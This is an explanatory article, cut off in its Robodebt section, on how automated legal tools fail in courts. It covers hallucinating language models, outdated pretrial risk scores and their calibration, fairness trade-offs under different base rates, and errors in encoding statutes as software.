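# Brittleness of automated legal tools and over-reliance on technology in courts

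## The automated tools courts use and how they can fail

Automated legal tools are computer programs that do part of a court's work or help produce what the court relies on. They calculate what someone owes, estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, look up precedents, draft orders, and convert breath samples into readings that prosecutors can use as evidence. They sometimes make mistakes that a person doing the same job would be unlikely to make. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) quotes an American federal judge describing a colleague who used AI to summarise the facts in a transcript and got a summary that included a witness who never testified.

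The story is second-hand, and the judge named neither the colleague nor the tool. It still makes sense that the story put the judge off, because a tired law clerk might leave out a witness or mix up two of them but would not usually make one up.

Much of the worry about these tools concerns brittleness, a tool's tendency to work well on cases like those its developers built it on and to fail, often without warning, on others. A program that reads scanned court forms may be almost perfect on typed ones but produce nonsense from handwriting, in the same format as its correct results. The Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte (2026), the heads of Germany's higher regional courts, ask for the opposite quality, which they call robustness, meaning that a system should cope with unexpected or new situations without producing worse results. Over-reliance means giving a tool's output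 more weight than its reliability in the case at hand justifies. A clerk who copies the nonsense into the file is over-relying on the program, though trusting the same program on a typed form is sensible.

### Four kinds of tool and what each one assumes

The simplest programs apply written rules. With a child-support calculator, a clerk enters two incomes and the number of nights the child spends with each parent, and the program calculates a monthly sum using a formula that a programmer took from the statute. The same inputs always give the same sum, and anyone with the formula can check the steps. For the sum to be right, the formula has to match current law and the form has to cover the family's circumstances, which it may not do if the child spends half the year with a grandmother. Such a program can do harm even when it works as designed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, raised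 welfare debts on the assumption that people earn their annual income in equal fortnightly amounts. Rule-based software is also less regulated than more sophisticated systems. The German court presidents point out that plain if-then systems fall outside the European Union's AI Act.

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested or to miss court. Many American courts consult the Public Safety Assessment when they decide on release before trial. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record to produce scores from one to six. Developers, not legislatures, derive the weights behind scores like these from training data, the past cases or texts used to build a statistical tool or a language model. For a risk score, the training data might be the records of everyone a county released between 2012 and 2016.

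The score is right only if today's defendants behave much as those people did. Suppose the county starts texting defendants a reminder the day before a hearing. Fewer of them miss court, but the program has no input for text messages and keeps scoring people at the old rates. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the cases on which the court now uses the tool. It damages the tool's calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. When a tool is well calibrated, about 30% of the people it scores at 30% miss court. After the reminders perhaps 18% do, so the score of 30% is now too high even though the software hasn't changed. Courts can detect this through validation, which means checking a tool's predictions against known outcomes in the place and period where they use it. In this example, the court would need to check last year's releases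 in this county, because the 2012 records or a study from another state would not reveal the problem.

Language models are the newest of these tools. Developers train them on large amounts of text, and they generate fluent prose in reply to a request, such as "summarise this motion" or "find authority for this point", often with documents attached. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, explain that the model samples from probabilities it acquired in training, so the same request can produce different answers on separate tries. The user therefore relies on the likely wording also being true. It often is on a point that thousands of judgments discuss, but this is less likely on an obscure question, in a small jurisdiction, or just after the law has changed. The result can be a hallucination, meaning generated content, such as a case citation or quotation, that has no basis in any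 source. A typical hallucinated citation has two plausible party names and a real series of law reports, but gives a page on which a different case begins.

A common remedy is retrieval, which means looking up documents and giving them to a language model so that it answers from them. If a tenant's lawyer asks about notice periods, the tool first searches a database for the statute and recent judgments, then writes an answer from the results. This works only if the search finds the right documents and the model reports them accurately. The invented witness casts doubt on the second condition, since the tool was supposed to be working from a transcript. Such errors can also reach issued orders. In 2025, a federal judge in Mississippi had to replace a restraining order after an AI-assisted draft got parties and quotations wrong.

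Other software produces the evidence itself. A breath-alcohol instrument estimates blood alcohol by multiplying the alcohol in the breath by a fixed ratio, usually 2,100 to 1 in the United States. People's actual ratios vary, so a reading close to the legal limit can be wrong for a particular driver even when the machine works properly. Programs that interpret mixed DNA samples calculate how much more likely the data would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if a stranger had. That figure also depends on assumptions, including how many people contributed. Because these outputs look like facts about the world, a judge can easily forget that somebody had to choose a model to produce them.

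### How a tool can be 98% accurate and still brittle

A single accuracy figure reveals very little about any of this. Take a tool that is right in 99% of routine cases and 50% of unusual ones, and let unusual cases be 2% of the total. Its overall accuracy is

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.9802,

or 98%. Over 10,000 cases it makes 98 mistakes in the 9,800 routine ones and 100 mistakes in the 200 unusual ones. More than half of all the errors land on 2% of the people, and if the question has a yes-or-no answer, a coin would serve those people just as well.

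A second tool that is right 97% of the time on every sort of case would make 300 mistakes instead of 198, but only 6 of them would fall on unusual cases. Which tool a court should prefer depends on how much harm an error does and who suffers it. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, describes focus groups with twelve British judges. One judge thought a cheap tool might do for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but struggled to see any role for AI in decisions that send someone to prison or take children into care.

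Testing can miss this weakness. A random sample of 100 cases contains two unusual ones on average, and about 13% of such samples contain none. The mix of cases can also change after the test. If a new statute makes 20% of the caseload unusual, the same program's accuracy drops from 98% to 89%.

Day-to-day users see a sample of outputs that makes the tool look even more reliable. If a tool is 98% accurate, a clerk who checks forty outputs in a row has roughly a 45% chance of finding no errors, and few people would check the next forty as carefully. That experience encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to stop looking for errors, because a machine produced it. A clerk shows this bias by looking up every citation in an intern's memo but filing the software's memo unread.

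One partial defence is to design the tool to withhold an answer when it is uncertain. Brazil's Supreme Court did this with VICTOR, a program that flags incoming appeals raising any of 28 recurring constitutional themes. According to Ferrari and colleagues, VICTOR returns "inconclusive" when a match is uncertain, and a civil servant reviews every result. The "inconclusive" label helps only to the extent that it catches the cases the program would get wrong. A brittle tool often gives wrong answers without flagging them as uncertain, so the civil servant's review is probably the more important safeguard.

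### How far use has gone

Courts mostly turn to these tools because they have too many cases. Brazil had about 83.8 million active proceedings in 2023, according to figures collected by Ferrari and colleagues, and the average judge there closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings every working day. In China, the number of cases has grown roughly thirtyfold since 1978, while the number of judges has grown threefold. Courts also use the tools to reduce costs and make rulings more consistent. Two people with the same claim ought to get the same answer, and software that compares thousands of judgments can show a judge where similar claims got different ones.

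The best evidence for the United States is a survey by Jaitley and colleagues, mostly based at Northwestern University. In December 2025 they wrote to a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. Over 60% of those who replied had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Of the respondents, 45.5% said their court administration had offered no training, and 24.1% had no official policy for their chambers.

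The response rate was only 22.3%, which seriously limits the survey. The researchers give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error, not the possibility that the judges who answered differ from those who did not. They acknowledge that the bias could run either way, since judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, while some who use it quietly may have chosen not to. If none of the 390 judges who did not respond used AI, the true share in the sample would be about 14%, and if all of them did, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the data are too weak to support a flat claim that "most federal judges use AI". *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) goes further and gives the figure as 60% of "US judges", although the survey left out state courts, where most American judges sit.

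Private arbitration has given software a larger role, at least nominally. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, through its joint body AAA-ICDR (2025), launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, provided both parties agree to use it. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) describes the process. The software extracts the claims and writes a case summary, which both parties check. A human arbitrator reviews the summary and the parties' comments, directs the software to produce a legal analysis and a draft award, then revises the draft and issues it.

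In its fact sheet, AAA-ICDR (2025) says the AI does not decide cases on its own. The association's chief technology officer, whom Suttle quotes, describes the whole concept as "to let the AI lead", with a human there to review and validate. Both statements can be true, but they suggest rather different amounts of human work. The fact sheet also claims time savings of 20–25% and cost savings of at least 35%. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had still not issued its first award in March 2026, so these figures cannot come from completed cases.

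Starting narrowly is a sensible guard against brittleness, since new cases should closely resemble the 1,500 old awards. The association considers the tool unsuitable for now for cases with live witnesses or complex facts. The association also plans to expand into other industries and higher-value claims, and each expansion will bring cases less like the awards the tool was trained on.

German courts have focused their automation on air passenger claims. Specialised firms file claims for delayed and cancelled flights in bulk, with long briefs that, the Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg complains, consist entirely of stock passages. The local court in Cologne, where Lufthansa has its seat, had around 37,300 cases, according to a document of the Landtag NRW, the state parliament. Frankfurt responded with a tool called Frauke (Frankfurter Urteils-Konfigurator Elektronisch). In its presentation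 of the tool, IBM (2024) says that Frauke extracts the details of a case from the briefs, takes the legal outcome, and proposes matching text blocks with those details filled in. Frauke combines two kinds of tool and relies on the assumptions of both, that the extraction reads the flight and the delay correctly and that the text block reflects current law.

Frankfurt tested Frauke, but it is unclear whether judges there still use it. The Hessisches Ministerium der Justiz's *Neues aus dem Forum KI* (2025) describes MAKI, a different project for passenger claims. Lower Saxony leads MAKI, which builds several language models into the electronic case file.

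Estonia has a semi-automated payment-order procedure for modest money claims that the debtor does not contest, which is closer to the child-support calculator than to a judge. The country has a reputation for going much further, largely because of 2019 press reports about a "robot judge" for small claims, but its justice ministry denied in 2022 that it was building one.

Brazil and China have gone furthest in building AI into their courts. The Rio de Janeiro state court's ASSIS drafts decisions from the case file and earlier rulings, and the Brazilian Supreme Court's MARIA drafts summaries of opinions for the justices to edit. A binding resolution issued by Brazil's National Council of Justice in March 2025 requires human review of generated text before it enters a decision, and forbids predicting reoffending from personality traits or behavioural profiles. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal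 judge who helped draft that resolution, so the account is well informed but hardly detached.

Ferrari and colleagues rely on public documents and other people's research for China, so their claims about it need more caution. They describe a national system that finds similar past cases, suggests outcomes and drafts judgments, and a Shanghai program, System 206, that helps judges check evidence in criminal cases. Studies of System 206 found that courts used it mainly in simple, high-volume cases and that it had not necessarily lived up to its promise. The database of published judgments behind much of this work holds about 163 million documents, but courts do not publish everything, and nobody has fully accounted for what is missing. A newer national model, FaXin, alerts a supervisor whenever a judge's decision departs from its recommendation, and the record counts in the judge's performance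 review. This gives judges a reason to agree with the software even when it is wrong, and developers train the next version on data that includes these decisions.

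## Checking a risk score against the people it will be used on

A court can check a risk score more directly than it can check a drafted judgment, because for most of the people it releases, it knows within a year or two whether they returned to court. Courts can still go a long time without checking. New York City used one pretrial score from 2003 until late 2019, so judges in 2018 were reading predictions based on how people behaved before smartphones.

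### How New York City builds its score

The city's current tool, the Release Assessment, is a good example because its weights are public. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA), a non-profit under contract to the city, interviews people in the holding cells before their first court appearance and gives the score to the judge, the prosecutor and the defence. *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020) describes how two research teams developed the tool from records of 1.6 million arrests between 2009 and 2015. They tried about 2,000 ways of measuring convictions, warrants, pending cases and community ties, and kept eight factors that together predicted missed hearings well.

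The teams then used logistic regression, which finds the weights that best fit past outcomes, and rounded each weight to a whole number of points. University of Chicago Urban Labs' *Updating the NYC CJA Release Assessment* lists the results. A warrant for missing court in the past year has a weight of 0.738 and lowers the score by 6 points, while a felony conviction in the past ten years has a weight of 0.128 and lowers it by 1.

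Everyone starts with 25 points. A man scores 15 if he has a warrant from eighteen months ago (minus 4), one misdemeanour conviction from two years ago (minus 1), another case pending (minus 3) and less than three years in total at his last two addresses (minus 2). According to CJA's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026), 62 out of 100 people who score between 12 and 15 attend every required hearing. If his charge is a misdemeanour, the tool recommends release on recognizance, meaning on a promise to return, without bail or supervision. If the charge is a felony, the tool advises the judge to "consider all options".

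The 62% is a prediction, but the recommendation depends on a cut-off that the researchers chose. They set each cut-off so that the projected number of people missing court roughly matched the number who had missed it in 2014. For misdemeanours, a cut-off of 12 points gave a projection of 5,836 people missing court, compared with 5,648 who actually had. They made the cut-off stricter for violent felonies, although released people facing those charges missed court less often (9.7%) than people charged with misdemeanours (13.7%). With these cut-offs, the new tool recommended release on recognizance for 88.4% of people, compared with 34.8% for the 2003 tool. Among people the old tool had advised against releasing this way but who were released anyway, 80% attended every hearing.

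Each of these ingredients can go out of date. The outcome may become rarer, for example if police make fewer arrests. Changes in policing also alter people's records, so a teenager whose conduct would have led to two drug arrests in 1995 may have none today. A factor's meaning can change too, even if the question stays the same. Having no phone was fairly ordinary in 2003, but people without one now are probably in much more trouble. Some changes matter very little, though. New York expunged certain marijuana convictions after the teams had built the model, and this altered the recommendation in fewer than 1% of cases.

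### Ranking and calibration

A validation has to check whether the score ranks people correctly and whether its percentages are accurate. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome got a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who did not. Suppose two defendants who missed court had predicted risks of 50% and 20%, and two who attended had 30% and 10%. Pairing each defendant who missed court with each who attended gives four pairs. In three of them, the defendant who missed court had the higher predicted risk, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

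Halving all four predictions changes every percentage a judge reads but leaves their order the same, so the AUC is still 0.75. A good AUC is therefore no evidence of calibration.

One simple check of calibration is to fit a straight line through zero, with predicted risk on the horizontal axis and actual outcomes on the vertical axis. A slope of 1 means that predictions were right on average, and a slope of 0.5 means that the outcome happened about half as often as predicted. For decisions about detention, calibration is arguably more important than ranking, because the riskiest quarter of a very safe group is still fairly safe, and a judge who sees only the ranking might jail people from it.

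### Predictions for people born ten years later

Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, measured how the results of both checks change when a model is used on a younger generation. They took a study of 1,057 Chicagoans, whose childhood circumstances interviewers had recorded since the mid-1990s, and matched it to Illinois arrest records up to 2020. They built models on the participants born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to participants born in the mid-1990s. The simpler model used six facts, including sex, race, self-control in adolescence and family poverty, and a fuller one used 35.

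| | Older group | Younger group |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, simpler model | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| AUC, fuller model | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Calibration slope, simpler model | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Calibration slope, fuller model | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Ranking got somewhat worse, but calibration failed badly. The slope was 0.53, so if a judge saw a predicted risk of 40%, the actual risk of arrest would be about 21% (0.40 × 0.53). The predictions were 1/0.53 = 1.89 times the true rate, an overprediction of 89%. The fuller model overpredicted by 56%. Montana and colleagues call this systematic error cohort bias.

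Although AUC fell only modestly, the old models often picked out different people as high-risk than models trained on the younger group did. The researchers trained this second set of models and compared which people each set placed in the riskiest quarter. Across eight comparisons, the overlap averaged only 53%, where picking people at random would give 25%. The newer models are estimates too, so this doesn't prove that the old models misplaced everyone on whom the two sets differed. But when the researchers stayed within the older group and varied the statistical method and the set of factors, the overlap was between 65% and 98%, which suggests that most of the disagreement came from the change of generation.

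They also tested several simple explanations. Removing drug arrests, where police have the most discretion, made almost no difference. Adding a recent arrest as a factor helped, but the slopes rose only to 0.60 and 0.74, which still means overpredictions of about 67% and 35%. Scaling down all of the simpler model's predictions would not have fixed it, because the factors' relationship to arrest had changed. For example, having a first-generation immigrant as a caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group but a higher risk in the younger group. However, which factors shifted depended on the version of the model, so with a sample this size, the evidence that the relationships are unstable is stronger than the evidence for any single reversal.

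It is uncertain how much of this applies to courts. The participants were a cross-section of Chicago's young people, not defendants, and the models relied mainly on childhood circumstances, whereas court tools rely mainly on criminal records. The window of seven or eight years is much longer than a typical pretrial case. The study also covered an unusually steep fall in arrests, with the main types dropping by at least two-thirds in Chicago. Its records stop in 2020, and the researchers note in the 2023 paper that many of these trends have since levelled off or reversed, so a tool built on the years with few arrests could underpredict. They recommend repeating the analysis on people already in the justice system. Until someone does, the 89% is better evidence that scores can become badly outdated than an estimate of the error in any particular court's scores.

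Robert Sampson, one of the four researchers, developed the argument in a later essay for Vital City. He reports that by age 20, people born in the mid-1990s had been arrested at half the rate of those born in the early to mid-1980s, and that the drop was largest among the most disadvantaged, particularly poor Black youth. An outdated score would presumably exaggerate risk most for them. Sampson thinks regular updates are necessary but not enough, because the models also need to account for how the risk factors themselves change from one generation to the next. He does not want courts to give up predictive tools, and points out that people are biased too.

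### What New York found when it checked again

New York City rechecked its tool on cases from 2022 and 2023. *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025) presents the revalidation, and *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) reports its main results. The AUC was 0.796, and 90% of the released people whom the tool had recommended for release on recognizance attended every hearing. On the 2014 data, the same tool had an AUC of 0.677, barely above the 0.670 of the tool from 2003. Part of the improvement may be due to the bail reform of 2020, which ended bail for most lesser charges. Courts then probably released a wider range of people, and people who differ a lot are easier to rank.

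The percentages attached to the scores had meanwhile changed. CJA's *Updating the Data* (2026) announced new ones in March. The table compares them with the 2014 estimates.

| Score | Attended every hearing, 2014 estimate | CJA's 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93.0% | 96% |
| 23–24 | 89.1% | 93% |
| 21–22 | 86.8% | 89% |
| 19–20 | 82.3% | 83% |
| 16–18 | 76.3% | 72% |
| 12–15 | 71.0% | 62% |
| 9–11 | 63.0% | 48% |
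| 7–8 | 56.8% | 42% |
| 4–6 | 49.9% | 33% |
| 0–3 | 41.7% | 30% |

People with high scores now attend more often than the old figures predicted, and people with low scores attend much less often. With the 2014 mix of scores, these errors nearly cancel out, and both columns give the same average attendance to within a fraction of a percentage point. A court that compared only the averages would have concluded that nothing was wrong, even though the figures for the lowest-scoring 15% of defendants were off by 9 to 17 points.

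The two columns may not be strictly comparable. The 2014 figures include estimates of whether people who stayed in jail would have attended if released, and it is unclear whether the new figures do. But leaving these people out would normally raise the attendance rate, so it would not explain the drop at the bottom. The man with 15 points has gone from a 71% chance of attending to 62%, though his answers have not changed. The cut-offs in 2026 are also the same as in Peterson's 2020 account, although the projections that justified them used the old rates.

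The factors could also be improved. Goh and colleagues cite research finding that, in 2022 cases, people charged with felony weapons offences were more likely than others to return to court, and people charged with property offences were less likely. The score does not include the type of charge. Still, New York has done most of what Montana and colleagues recommend, and its experience is fair evidence that a maintained score can stay useful, with the reservation that CJA checked its own tool.

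### Equally accurate models that classify people differently

A score that passes both checks is only one of many that would have passed. Singh and Castillo (2026) studied this in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, using data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi combines 43 factors to estimate whether a prisoner will return to prison within five years of release. Prison staff use it in evaluations that judges consider when deciding on parole. From about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019, the researchers generated 78 alternative scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, so any of them would have been a reasonable choice.

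Two of these systems picked at random gave the same person the same classification 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people released in 2019. For the rest, the classification depended at least partly on which system the prison service adopted. Most of those people were close to the cut-off.

Singh and Castillo read this as reassuring, since models of similar accuracy could in theory disagree far more often. That is fair for the average case, but it means less to a prisoner near the cut-off whom an equally good formula would have called low-risk. They suggest giving each person the lowest risk that any of the candidate systems produces. In their test on 2019 releases, this cut the share of people wrongly labelled as likely to return, among those who stayed out, from 43% to 28%. It also raised the share of returning prisoners whom the system missed from 17% to 31%, so the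 public would bear some of the added risk.

In the study, RisCanvi's accuracy on the 2019 releases was 71.5%. Predicting that nobody would return to prison would have been right 71% of the time, because only 29% did. RisCanvi missed 84.3% of the people who returned, though that figure depends on where one draws the line between its risk levels.

### Fairness when groups have different base rates

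Cohort bias affected every racial group that Montana and colleagues examined. The simpler model's slopes were between 0.45 and 0.60 for white, Black and Latino participants, so it overpredicted arrests by at least two-thirds in each group. Even if a court removed every racial difference from such a score, the score would still overstate how dangerous young defendants are. Inflated scores can also widen existing inequality, because groups that face courts more often are subject to more decisions based on those scores.

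The best-known argument about fairness concerns COMPAS, the commercial score at issue in *State v. Loomis*. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) summarises the dispute. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be scored as higher risk. Critics replied that such error rates have to be read alongside each group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome being predicted. More of the Black defendants had prior arrests, which predict further arrests, so more of them got high scores.

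Both sides' figures can be correct. A hypothetical tool gives two scores, high and low, and is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 60% of those who score high and 20% of those who score low are later rearrested. The base rate of rearrest is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, rearrested | 450 | 150 |
| High score, not rearrested | 300 | 100 |
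| Low score, rearrested | 50 | 150 |
| Low score, not rearrested | 200 | 600 |
| False positive rate (high scores among those not rearrested) | 300/500 = 60% | 100/700 = 14% |
| False negative rate (low scores among those rearrested) | 50/500 = 10% | 150/300 = 50% |

A high score means the same thing in both groups, but someone in group A who would have stayed out of trouble is about four times as likely to get one as their counterpart in group B. If a court detained everyone with a high score, it would needlessly jail 300 people from group A and 100 from group B.

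Better engineering cannot remove this conflict. Write *p* for a group's base rate, *v* for the share of high scorers who are rearrested, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. Counting the people in each cell gives

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − FNR).

For group A this is 1 × 0.667 × 0.9 = 0.6, as in the table. If *v* is the same in both groups but the base rate *p* differs, the first factor differs, so the groups cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR unless the tool's high scores are never wrong. A court therefore has to choose between equal *v* and equal error rates, and a vendor who promises both is mistaken or is using one of the terms loosely.

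The harder disagreement is over whether the base rates reflect real differences in crime. Rearrest records reflect both crime and policing. If police stop one group more often for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still exaggerate how much crime that group commits. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make this argument and say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. They also acknowledge that there are reliable data only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes, so the lack of evidence cannot settle the question in either direction. They find that models like COMPAS worsen the racial bias in the underlying data, and that constraining the models to be fairer need not make them less accurate about violent crime. If that holds up, the supposed trade-off between fairness and public safety arises partly because the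 models predict the wrong outcome.

Predicting court attendance avoids some of this, because missing a hearing depends less on where police patrol. In the 2022–2023 revalidation, New York's tool recommended release on recognizance for 85% of Black, 86% of Hispanic and 81% of white people. Goh and colleagues suggest that predicting attendance may explain why the tool lacks the racial pattern critics found in others. Similar recommendation rates do not prove equal calibration. Among people released in 2014, 14.5% of Black and 9.9% of white defendants missed court. Checking whether a score of 15 means the same for everyone would require the attendance rate at each score for each group.

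### Whether judges predict any better

Defenders of risk scores can accept much of this and reply that nobody validates the alternative, which is a judge's own guess. A study by Goh and colleagues of 251,917 New York arraignments between 2021 and 2023 gives this reply some support. It found that judges were less likely to release people with earlier warrants or convictions, or with no current address, even when the tool recommended release. The score had already deducted points for those facts, so the judges appear to have counted them twice. When the tool recommended release on recognizance for people charged with violent felonies, judges granted it to 43% of white defendants and 26% of Black defendants. Differences in charges, records and other measured factors accounted for about half of that gap.

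Montana and colleagues suggest that people may also have cohort bias. A judge who learned the job in 1993, for example, might still expect defendants to be like those of 1993. Singh and Castillo cite research in which both lay people and experts tended to overestimate the risk of reoffending.

None of this directly compares a score with judges who predicted the same outcome for the same defendants. Courts learn what happened only to the people they released. If a judge jailed a man because he said in court that he would not return, the attendance figures exclude him, and the 90% attendance among released people is no evidence that the judge was wrong about him. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes from recorded factors, as New York's did, but the estimate cannot include anything the judge saw that nobody recorded. Judges may also have been considering more than attendance, since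 New York law requires them to.

On the other side, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that COMPAS is right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as people with no criminal justice expertise. That is a poor result for a commercial product, though the comparison is with lay people rather than judges, and overall accuracy does not measure calibration. On balance, a recent, locally checked score plausibly predicts court attendance better than most judges do unaided. The case is much weaker for a score that nobody has checked in ten years, because whatever advantage it once had came from data about other people.

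### How to carry out a local validation

A risk score that has been validated elsewhere may still fail with local defendants. Policy Research Associates report that one widely used pretrial tool failed to predict missed hearings among Native American defendants in rural South Dakota. Earlier validation studies had not included that group or setting. A document from Yolo County, California, warns of the same problem with a tool that researchers built in Ohio and that more than 50 jurisdictions have adopted. A court or a defence lawyer can ask whether anyone has taken the following steps with local cases.

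1. Define the outcome and the period. "Missed court" could mean any late arrival or only an absence that led to a warrant, and New York counts the second. The definition should match the decision that the judge has to make, so a score for rearrest should not support a decision about attendance.

2. Collect recent local cases that have finished, with the scores as the judge saw them at the time. Unfinished cases make a tool look too good. In March 2020, people with New York's top score had an attendance rate of 97.7%, but only about 40% of the cases had ended, and Peterson expected the figure to fall.

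3. Check the inputs. An excellent formula still gives the wrong score if the warrant on the file belongs to someone else. For this reason CJA's *Release Assessment Validation Plan* included sending observers to court to note when lawyers or judges disputed the information in its reports.

4. Calculate the AUC, and compare it with the figure from the tool's original study and with that of any simpler score the court could use instead.

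5. Compare predicted and observed rates at every score, because errors at the top and bottom can cancel out in the average. The number of people at each score matters here. With 100 people and a true rate near 50%, chance alone can move the observed rate by about 10 percentage points either way, and it takes about 400 people to halve that.

6. Repeat the last two checks by race, sex, age and type of charge, and report false positive and false negative rates for each group. A small county may need to pool several years or work with its neighbours. If the numbers are still too small, the report should say that the tool's performance for that group is unknown.

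7. Count the people who stayed in jail, and show how the results would change if they had done much better or much worse than similar people who got out.

8. Match the repair to the fault. If the ranking holds but the percentages are off, new percentages may be enough, followed by a fresh look at the cut-offs. If the factors have changed their meaning, someone has to estimate the weights again, perhaps giving recent cases more influence, and then test the new version on cases that played no part in building it.

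9. Set a date for the next check. UNM Institute for Social Research's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* cites a recommendation from the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies to revalidate every two to three years. A new bail law, a change in arrest policy or the start of text reminders is a reason to do it sooner.

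## Checking software that applies fixed legal rules

Somebody has to check a child-support calculator by comparing its answers with the law. The calculator makes no predictions, so a court cannot find its mistakes by waiting to see what happens, as it can with a risk score.

Software that applies fixed legal rules has no training data, but it is brittle for a related reason. Its programmers chose one reading of the law and one set of assumptions about the facts, and the program applies both to every case until someone edits it. This can go wrong when the programmers had to give a vague statutory term a precise meaning, when they left out an exception, or when the law changes and nobody updates the code.

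### Vague terms and apparently clear ones

Legal theorists call a term open-textured if its meaning is clear in ordinary cases and uncertain at the edges. Their stock example, from a 1958 debate between H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller, is a rule against vehicles in the park. A car is plainly a vehicle. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) discusses the harder case of a truck that stands in the park as a memorial. On one view the rule does not cover the truck, because it poses no comparable risk. A park keeper can leave that question until somebody proposes a memorial, but a programmer has to settle it when defining "vehicle" and probably won't notice doing so.

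The usual advice is to code only the clear rules. Surden argues in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* that some areas of law are more determinate than others, leaving officials less room to reach different results. Personal income tax is a common example. The Australian commentators cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also think that code suits prescriptive rules, and that a person should decide wherever a provision calls for judgement.

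People are not very good at telling which legal rules are clear, and even a rule with numerical conditions may be unclear. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) warns that laws with such conditions are especially prone to absurd mathematical consequences, and takes its examples from European traffic regulations. Some of those problems could have gone unnoticed even if the legislature had written the law in a form close to code.

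### Fifty-two programs for the same speed limits

In 2013 Lisa Shay and three colleagues presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce the same speed limits, which look about as clear as a law can be. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and each programmer worked alone on a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the car was a Toyota Prius and that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, who had two weeks to finish. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and gave others a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had reviewed.

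For this one commute, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor sample above the limit.

The programmers all had the same speeds and limits, but they had to answer questions that a speed limit leaves open. If the sensor takes a reading every second and the driver spends five minutes at 2 mph over the limit, a program that treats every reading as an offence issues 300 tickets. A program that merges consecutive readings into one offence issues one ticket, or two if the driver slows to the limit for a second halfway through. With a tolerance of 5 mph, which many police officers allow, the program issues none. The real car also went over the limit on hills while its cruise control was set exactly to the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all said no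 except one, who wanted a back door for herself.

*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether programmers encode law more accurately with legal help. Fifteen teams turned part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool for advising lay people. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and none of the participants recognised the errors in what they had built. An experienced bankruptcy lawyer might have caught more than a student did, but the study is still a good reason not to accept a lawyer's involvement as evidence that the code is right.

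Agreeing on definitions beforehand seems to help people code laws consistently. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites research in which legally trained people coded the Australian Copyright Act and reached different results unless they had first agreed on the key terms.

Literal enforcement may also not be what anyone wanted. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), co-written by all four researchers from the speed-limit experiment, argues that legislatures wrote many laws on the assumption that police would be lenient and would miss most offences. It recommends that agencies that automate one stage of enforcement keep human discretion at another. Red-light cameras already allow a little leniency, often a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of automated umpiring, likewise found a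 deliberate gap between a clear written rule and the version that the technology enforces. Such a gap is fairly harmless if someone with authority chose and published it, but in the speed-limit experiment students chose it.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed because it got the facts wrong. The scheme began in 2015 and sought to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that it relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

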